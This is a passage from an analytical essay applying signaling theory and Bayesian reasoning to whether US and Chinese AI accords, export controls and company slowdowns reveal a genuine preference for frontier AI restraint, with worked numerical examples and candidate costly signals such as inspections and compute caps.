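### Small steps toward larger ones

Supporters of the accords can accept everything so far and still argue that the skeptic overlooks that agreements build on one another and that the early ones are supposed to be easy.

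In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a strategy he called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction", or GRIT. Under GRIT, a government in a hostile rivalry announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out, and invites the other side to respond in kind. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be a little larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government has risked little and can retaliate.

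President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. By August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Twenty years later, Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, also tried to improve relations with Moscow in steps. According to the historian Kieninger, the theory was that the experience of solving small problems would make big ones easier to solve.

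An easy accord can make a serious proposal to limit frontier AI more likely without revealing anything about either government. Officials get to know their counterparts, agree on what terms mean and find out whom to call. Suppose the chance that one side will ever make such a proposal is 5 percent without the accord and 15 percent with it. That would be a large benefit, and it would be just as large if every government were willing to sign the accord. An observer should wait to revise their estimate of a government's willingness to accept limits until it responds to the serious proposal, since that response is much more likely to depend on how willing it is.

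Small steps can also build trust directly, but only if they are not too small. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The best opening step is small enough for a trustworthy player to risk, but large enough that an untrustworthy one would rather cheat immediately.

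Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, nearly all of them students. Each player secretly had one of two rankings, which match the restraint-preferring and lead-preferring types, and played two rounds with the same partner. These were the payoffs in the second round:

| What happens | Restraint-preferring player gets | Lead-preferring player gets |
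|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Only the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Only the player cooperates | $0 | $0 |

The first round used the second round's payoffs multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 2, so it could be anywhere from one-fifth to twice as important as the second.

These figures show why a very small first step fails. Suppose one partner in three is restraint-preferring and will trust anyone who cooperates in the first round. A lead-preferring player who fakes cooperation can exploit such a partner in the second round and gain 67 cents, or about 22 cents averaged over all partners. Faking costs 33 cents if the first round is as important as the second, but less than 7 cents if it is only one-fifth as important. It is therefore worthwhile only while the first round is less than about two-thirds as important as the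 second. A restraint-preferring player is willing to risk cooperating until the first round is twice as important as the second.

People in the laboratory behaved roughly this way, but less neatly. Players who preferred restraint made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round when that round was least important, and nearly 85 percent when it was most important. Since about half of all players preferred restraint, the likelihood ratio of cooperating was below 1.5 in the first case and between 5 and 6 in the second. An analyst who began with a 30 percent probability that a player preferred restraint would, after seeing that player cooperate, raise it to 39 percent at most in the first case and to about 70 percent in the second.

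The experiment also gives some support to pessimists. When players knew that only one in three partners preferred restraint, 60 to 80 percent of pairs in which both players preferred restraint failed to cooperate in the second round, even with a first step of about the right size. Kydd's theory, by contrast, implies that trustworthy players can find a suitable first step however suspicious they are. Yoder and Haynes conclude that reassurance eases the security dilemma but does not remove it.

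The AI accords require a far smaller sacrifice than even the smallest step in this experiment. By keeping the Lima pledge or attending a day of talks, a lead-preferring government surely gives up much less than one-fifth of what it would lose by holding back its laboratories. It would gladly accept so small a loss to make its rival less wary. The accords could still be the start of a GRIT-like sequence, but the steps in such a sequence get larger. Between Woodside and Shenzhen, the two governments covered more subjects and set up more channels, but each still had to give up almost nothing.

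Kennedy's 1963 offer was more demanding than that, because stopping tests meant giving up something weapons designers on both sides used. It therefore supports taking larger steps better than it supports drawing strong conclusions from small ones.

### Adding up easy accords

Even several low-cost accords together are weak evidence of frontier restraint. If each has the easy accord's likelihood ratio of about 1.06, four independent signatures raise the analyst's estimate only from 30 to 35 percent. It would take 39 such signatures to match the one hard step in the earlier example.

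And the signatures are unlikely to be independent. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance, for either type, that the leader simply wants calmer relations with the other side and will sign anything harmless. Otherwise the government considers each accord on its merits. It then signs with probability 0.75 if it is restraint-preferring and 0.50 if it is lead-preferring. Each accord taken alone still has the familiar probabilities:

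- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95 from a restraint-preferring government
- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.90 from a lead-preferring government

For all four accords together, the probabilities are

- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75⁴ = 0.863 from a restraint-preferring government
- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.50⁴ = 0.813 from a lead-preferring government

The ratio is still only 1.06, so the estimate after four signatures is 31 percent, about the same as after one. Each new signature makes it more likely that the leader only wants calmer relations, and in that case none of the signatures is evidence about frontier restraint.

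In this example, a government that signed three of the accords and refused the fourth would end up at 42 percent, higher than one that signed all four. The refusal shows that the government is not signing everything for the sake of good relations, which makes its three signatures informative. With other numbers, the refusal could lower the estimate by more than the signatures raise it, but an observer may learn more from a selective government than from one that always agrees.

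The accords of 2023 and 2024 seem to share causes. Biden and Xi were trying to steady relations after the balloon incident, and both wanted to look responsible to developing countries. The same leaders and many of the same officials worked on all of them. The 2026 dialogue is more independent of these accords on the American side, because the president had changed, but it was also part of a package with tariff cuts and a state visit. Treating every accord as separate evidence would mostly mean counting these motives several times.

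### Why weak evidence is not evidence against restraint

The emptiness of the accords does not prove that both governments want to race, though some skeptics treat it as proof. If a government would sign whether or not it favored restraint, an analyst who thought restraint about 30 percent likely should stay near 30 after it signs, not drop to 10. Someone who began at 60 percent would also stay near 60, so the accords cannot settle the disagreement between them.

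A government that wants restraint might still not say so clearly. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and the company does not. If she tells the company, it will hire her for that task at an ordinary salary. If she keeps quiet, it will hire her as a well-paid manager and let her choose. She does better by saying nothing, even though she has nothing shameful to hide.

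A government that badly wants a deal on frontier AI is in a similar position. If it admits this, its rival can demand looser chip controls or trade concessions in return. Officials may also fear that domestic opponents will call them weak. A government may therefore stay silent about frontier limits whether or not it wants them.

The lack of any larger step since 2023 is only slightly more informative. In the earlier example, declining a hard step lowered the estimate from 30 to 21 percent, but that assumed the government had a real chance to take it. There is no public record of either government turning down a detailed offer to limit frontier development. If there was only a 10 percent chance that such an offer came up, in public or in private, a restraint-preferring government would have taken no hard step with probability 0.96, and a lead-preferring one with probability 0.995. Three years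 without a hard step should then lower the analyst's estimate only from 30 to about 29 percent.

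## What a costly signal of frontier restraint would be

A step toward frontier restraint is informative only if a government that prefers to lead would probably refuse to take it. Two studies that apply signaling theory to AI help show what such a step might involve, although their questions are somewhat different from this one.

### Signaling theory applied to AI

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote the earlier study, *Decoding Intentions* (2023), for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They gave examples from AI of each of Quek's four mechanisms and looked at three cases: military AI, "democratic AI" that respects human rights, and companies' release of large language models. They also warned that signals can have unintended costs. American statements about democratic AI, for instance, might alienate partners who don't share those values.

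Many of their examples are signals that a government of either type could easily send. They count votes in multilateral bodies as a way of tying hands, but the United States reversed its vote on military AI in 2025 without any obvious penalty. They also count registration rules for AI algorithms as a sunk cost, but a government racing for the lead might also want a register of what its companies are building.

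The later study, Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), uses "restraint" in a different sense. They ask how the United States, if it gained an overwhelming advantage from AI, could convince other countries that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They worry that a rival who expected to be at America's mercy might attack first. They exclude decisions not to develop such AI, so a government could show restraint in their sense while building as fast as it can.

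The obstacles they describe still apply to frontier restraint. In the power shift problem, as they call it, a penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that a government's type can change, though signaling theory usually treats it as fixed. Leaders are replaced, and the same leader may want different things once dominance is within reach.

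| Mechanism | Examples from CSET | Patell and Guest's view of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, UN votes, promises to test models | Helps, but the penalty is probably too small on its own |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration rules, test facilities | Poor, because an aggressive state would pay them too |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centers | Poor, for the same reason |
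| Reducible costs | More interpretable AI models, design standards | More promising, if the cost can be made large enough |

Patell and Guest cite Takei's (2025) survey experiment on tied hands, which found that audience costs can make assurances credible. The result is more encouraging than those of the experiments Yoder cited, but Patell and Guest still doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if breaking it benefited the country.

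Patell and Guest's main example of a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and keeps it if the owner breaks a promise. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today, and note that a sufficiently powerful country might take its chips back.

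"Foreclosure guarantees" are steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. For example, a country might build only AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse to. Its rival would then need to believe that the systems it knows about really have these limits and that the country has no others. The second is harder to check, and may require tracking much of the country's computing power. An agreement on frontier restraint would face the same difficulty.

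The steps they think the United States could take soon are milder, and none would slow an AI laboratory. The measures include appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over the use of force, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

### Giving up the chance to lead

The payoffs used earlier show why a sacrifice made in advance is not enough. Suppose a costly gesture would persuade the rival to hold back when it otherwise would not.

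| | Restraint-preferring type | Lead-preferring type |
|---|---|---|
| Open race, without the gesture | 1 | 1 |
| Rival holds back, and the government is free to choose | 3 (by holding back) | 3 (by pressing on) |
| Rival holds back, and the government must too | 3 | 2 |

If the gesture leaves the government free to choose, a government that prefers restraint and one that prefers a lead each gain 2 from making it. Both would accept a cost of 1.5 and neither would accept 2.5, so no cost separates them. If the gesture also removes the freedom to press on, the restraint-preferring government still gains 2, but the lead-preferring one gains only 1. Any cost between 1 and 2 then separates them, because only the restraint-preferring government would accept it.

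The power shift problem makes the first case worse. If leading alone were worth 10 to the lead-preferring type, it would give up as much as 9 to lull its rival, while an honest government would still give up no more than 2. Patell and Guest make essentially this objection to sunk costs, that the lead-preferring type has more to gain from being believed.

A deposit in escrow can deter cheating, but it has to be larger when leading alone is worth more. Suppose inspectors catch half of all violations. If leading alone is worth 3 and mutual restraint is worth 2, the lead-preferring type gains 1 by cheating, so a deposit above 2 is enough. If leading alone is worth 10, the deposit has to be above 16. Inspectors can also make mistakes. If they wrongly accused an honest government one time in 20, it would lose an average of 0.9 from a deposit of 18, nearly half of what it gains from the deal.

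### Five candidate acts

People who want frontier restraint have suggested many possible steps, and five kinds cover most of the ground.

| Act | Who pays | Could a lead-preferring government imitate it? | Could the rival observe it? | Risk if the rival does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting inspectors to data centers | Companies and the military, in lost secrecy | Yes, if it chooses the sites | Yes, at the sites visited | Secrets already seen are gone |
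| Reporting large training runs | Companies, slightly | Easily, by leaving some out | Only the report itself | Small |
| Capping computing power | Companies and their investors | Yes, if the cap is above its plans or it has hidden sites | Partly, from chips and electricity use | Falling behind until it lifts the cap |
| Delaying a state-backed model | The government and its laboratory | Yes, by delaying only the release | Poorly | A few months lost |
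| Putting limits in domestic law | Companies, and politicians who vote for it | Yes, with broad exemptions or weak enforcement | The text, yes; enforcement, partly | Being stuck with the limit |

Inspectors learn most when the host doesn't control where they go. A government with ten large data centers could open three and train its best model in a fourth. A government that prefers to lead would find it much harder to agree to list all its sites and let inspectors visit suspicious places that aren't on the list.

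Intrusive inspection has a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket plant in Utah, and American inspectors lived near one in Votkinsk, Russia. They checked for large objects that had to leave through a gate. An AI model can be sent out of a building over a cable, and an inspector who learned how it worked could take home information more valuable than a missile count. Equipment that checked how chips were used without exposing the model would reduce this risk, but Patell and Guest describe the technology for such checks as relatively nascent.

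Reporting is much easier to accept. In 2023, Biden ordered American companies to tell the US government about any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government could share similar reports with its rival. If it wanted to deceive, it would report only the runs that satellite pictures and electricity records might reveal anyway. The reports would still be useful because inspectors could check them later, but merely agreeing to report would be close to the easy accord.

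A cap on computing power restrains a country only if it is lower than what its laboratories would otherwise have used. The cap becomes looser over time, because better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same number of calculations. A cap on use alone would also let a government keep buying chips, leave them idle, and use them to train models quickly as soon as the deal broke down. A government that wants a lead would find a cap on use much more attractive than a cap on the chips themselves.

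A delay is the hardest of the five to interpret. Software is often late, and an outsider may not be able to tell a deliberate delay from a failed training run. A laboratory can also keep improving a model while postponing its release. The American government has fewer projects of its own to delay, since it mostly buys AI from companies. Patell and Guest mention its awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It would be more convincing to announce a condition beforehand, such as passing a particular safety test, and let foreign experts see whether the model had met it.

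Domestic law is the best answer to the type shift problem, at least in the United States, because a new president cannot repeal a statute alone. Affected companies would complain in public and might sue, so Beijing could see that the limits were real. The Chinese leadership can change a law, or stop enforcing it, much more easily, so the same law would constrain it less. In both countries an observer should check the exemptions first, because a law that excused military and intelligence projects would let a lead-preferring government continue the projects it cared about most.

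Legislators could reduce the risk of restraining alone by having the limit expire after a year unless the rival adopted a similar one. More of the governments that prefer restraint could then accept the risk of going first. But bluffing would also become less risky, because a government that prefers a lead would risk only a year of restraining alone.

An observer would learn more from these acts together than from any one alone, because a cap is easy to evade without inspection and inspectors need a limit to enforce. A reasonable first step might be a six-month cap, set below existing plans, with foreign inspectors at the largest sites. A government that preferred to keep a lead would have to sacrifice enough to make faking restraint unattractive, while an honest government could recover if its rival did not respond.

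### Export controls

The United States has already accepted one economic cost because of AI, by limiting what its chip companies can sell. It went further on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met at the Shenzhen summit, when the Commerce Department released a rule addressing Chinese companies that get around the ban on importing the best American chips by renting them in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts sales to third-party data centers in countries under US arms embargoes and adds a license requirement for five more countries.

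Export controls are costly to the United States because American chipmakers lose customers, and foreign data center operators may buy elsewhere. Compliance is also fairly easy to observe, at least for Beijing, because Chinese companies notice when they lose access. But cost and visibility are not enough to make export controls an excellent signal of frontier restraint.

Export controls slow the rival and leave the sender's own laboratories free, so they do not signal restraint. A government that prefers to hold a lead gains the most from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the aim as keeping foreign users from getting around existing restrictions and called the United States the global leader in the technology.

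But a restraint-preferring government might also impose export controls. If it thinks its rival would cheat, it has reason to keep the rival weak, and it may want controls it can trade away later. Amodei, who has called for slower AI development, also wants the United States to maintain its export controls. Suppose a restraint-preferring American government would have issued the November rule with probability 0.7, and a lead-preferring one with probability 0.9. An analyst who initially put the chance that the government preferred restraint at 30 percent would then lower it to 25 percent. The rule is modest evidence against a preference for restraint, even though it was costly.

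The bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had also proposed the AI incident channel to China. The people offering Beijing a dialogue were therefore also tightening its access to chips, and they evidently thought the two policies compatible.

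China may also be making a sacrifice. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under license, because China is trying to build its own chip industry (AsiaOne). If he is right, Chinese laboratories are doing without useful chips, which slows their frontier development for now. But a government hoping to lead later without depending on American suppliers would do the same.

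### The company slowdowns of September 2026

Some American companies said in 2026 that they wanted to slow their own development. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In September, Amodei announced what ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) called a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman "dialed back" development at OpenAI.

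Anthropic's firm commitments were narrower than the word "slowdown" suggests. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-step plan, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second step, common limits among companies in democratic countries, needed cooperation from other companies and some help from government. The third needed agreement with governments such as China's. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

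Critics doubted the motives behind the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company can benefit from rules that hold back its competitors. This is the problem of types on a smaller scale, because a company that wanted safety and one that wanted to protect its position could both have published the essay. Letting outsiders watch the training process is better evidence, since a company with bad practices to hide would have more to fear from being watched.

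Even a sincere company cannot show what its government wants. Trump did not order the slowdown, and he did not endorse it when he spoke to reporters in Ireland the day after Amodei's announcement. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He allowed that "we can put guardrails" but gave no details, and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings.

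That reaction is more informative than the slowdown. Presidents usually face resistance when they regulate an industry, but here several of its leaders were asking for limits, so it would have been unusually easy for a president who wanted limits to say so. Suppose a president who prefers restraint would still have dismissed the idea with probability 0.5, perhaps to keep leverage for Xi's visit eleven days later, and one who prefers a lead would have done so with probability 0.9. An analyst's estimated probability that the US president prefers restraint would then fall from 30 to 19 percent.

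Beijing may not clearly separate American companies from the US government. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao (2025) on how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Those researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Anyone who shares that view could see a company's slowdown as either a gesture or a trick by the US government.

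Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work without sacrificing the US lead in AI. A slowdown that keeps the lead is attractive to both types of American government, so adopting one would reveal little about which type Washington is. Such a slowdown might still make AI much safer.

Companies could also make limits easier for a government to adopt. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown would need several laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another (Quartz (2026)). If companies already had working arrangements for outside evaluators, a government could extend them to foreign inspectors.

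That has begun on a small scale. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic and that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, had advocated similar steps across the industry. He also proposed legislation with risk assessments, audits, and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. A law with such a speed limit would be a real act of frontier restraint by the United States. Advocating evaluators falls far short of that, but it is more than Trump had offered in Ireland.

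### Offers from the side that is behind

A country that trails in AI may propose limits because they would hold back its rival more than itself. The United States seems to have much more computing power for AI than China. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, although he had an interest in saying so. Suppose, for illustration, that American laboratories plan to use 100 units of computing power next year and Chinese laboratories plan to use 40.

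| Proposal | United States uses | China uses | United States gives up | China gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 50 units each | 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Cap of 30 units each | 30 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Both cut their plans by a quarter | 75 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

China would give up nothing under a cap of 50, so it could propose one whatever its type. Proposing that both sides cut by a quarter would reveal more than proposing a cap of 30, although China would give up 10 units either way. A cap of 30 would eliminate the American advantage, which a China that prefers to lead might consider well worth 10 units. If both sides cut by a quarter, China would stay just as far behind in relative terms.

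If a China that prefers restraint would offer the cap of 50 with probability 0.8, and a China that prefers a lead would offer it with probability 0.7, the offer would raise an analyst's estimate that China prefers restraint from 30 to only 33 percent. If the probabilities for the quarter cut were 0.2 and 0.02, that offer would raise the estimate from 30 to 81 percent. China's willingness to be bound is therefore weaker evidence of restraint here than its willingness to be bound while the other side keeps its lead.

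By the same reasoning, an American proposal that both sides cut by a quarter would reveal little, because it would preserve the American lead. An American offer of equal caps would reveal much more, because it would give up that lead. Each government's most convincing offer is therefore the one its rival would most like to receive, which fits Yoder's argument that a convincing arms control deal has to favor the receiver. This also explains why neither government is in a hurry to make such an offer.

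Leading powers sometimes make such offers. In 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battle cruisers, many of them still under construction. The United States had the money to outbuild everyone else, but it gave up less than it seemed to, because Congress was reluctant to pay for the new ships. Still, Hughes named the ships, so other governments could see exactly what he was offering, and the conference produced a treaty.

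China has not publicly made an offer of this kind, only broader and less demanding ones. At the White House in September 2026, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as some openness to boundaries. His use of "development" is notable because most earlier statements about human control concerned how people use AI. But he proposed no boundary, and a government that hoped to catch up would like its rival to worry about boundaries.

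Some of Xi's other remarks from that visit suggested a concern with how AI is used. According to the Chinese summary of the talks, he told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). A country can crack down on criminals who misuse AI without slowing its best laboratories.

### Whether either government has accepted a costly limit

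Neither government has publicly accepted a costly limit on its own frontier development. Their joint announcements include none of the five candidate acts, and neither government has taken one alone in a form that would clearly hold back its leading laboratories.

Trump's position barely changed between September and November. He arrived at the September summit wanting to keep AI "exactly where it is", and in Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The dialogue and incident channel he accepted in between do not restrict American companies. Congress could impose limits without a proposal from him, but *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI.

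Xi has sounded more willing, but there is no matching act to report. According to Xinhua, he said in Shenzhen that keeping relations on track depended on "concrete action" to carry out what the leaders had agreed. They had not agreed on any limit to frontier development, so he could carry out everything they had agreed without slowing any training run. China does regulate AI services more tightly than the United States does in some respects, particularly the content they may show the public, but restricting content is different from limiting how capable the models become.

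A government might have secretly told its largest laboratory to hold back a model, or privately made an offer that the other side is still considering. Outsiders would not know about either, and the rival might not know about the instruction to the laboratory. A secret limit can make the world safer, but it cannot reassure a rival that cannot see it.

Analysts who spoke to ABC News after the September summit thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which made aggressive joint action very difficult. Her description fits both a government that prefers a lead and one that prefers restraint but does not yet trust the other side.

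Garekar judged that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious incident. Observers may learn less from limits adopted after such an incident than from limits adopted now. A government that prefers a lead might stop its laboratories for a few months out of fear or in response to public anger, while planning to resume as soon as it could. Observers would have to wait to see whether it kept the limits once the fear had faded and its rival was still holding back.
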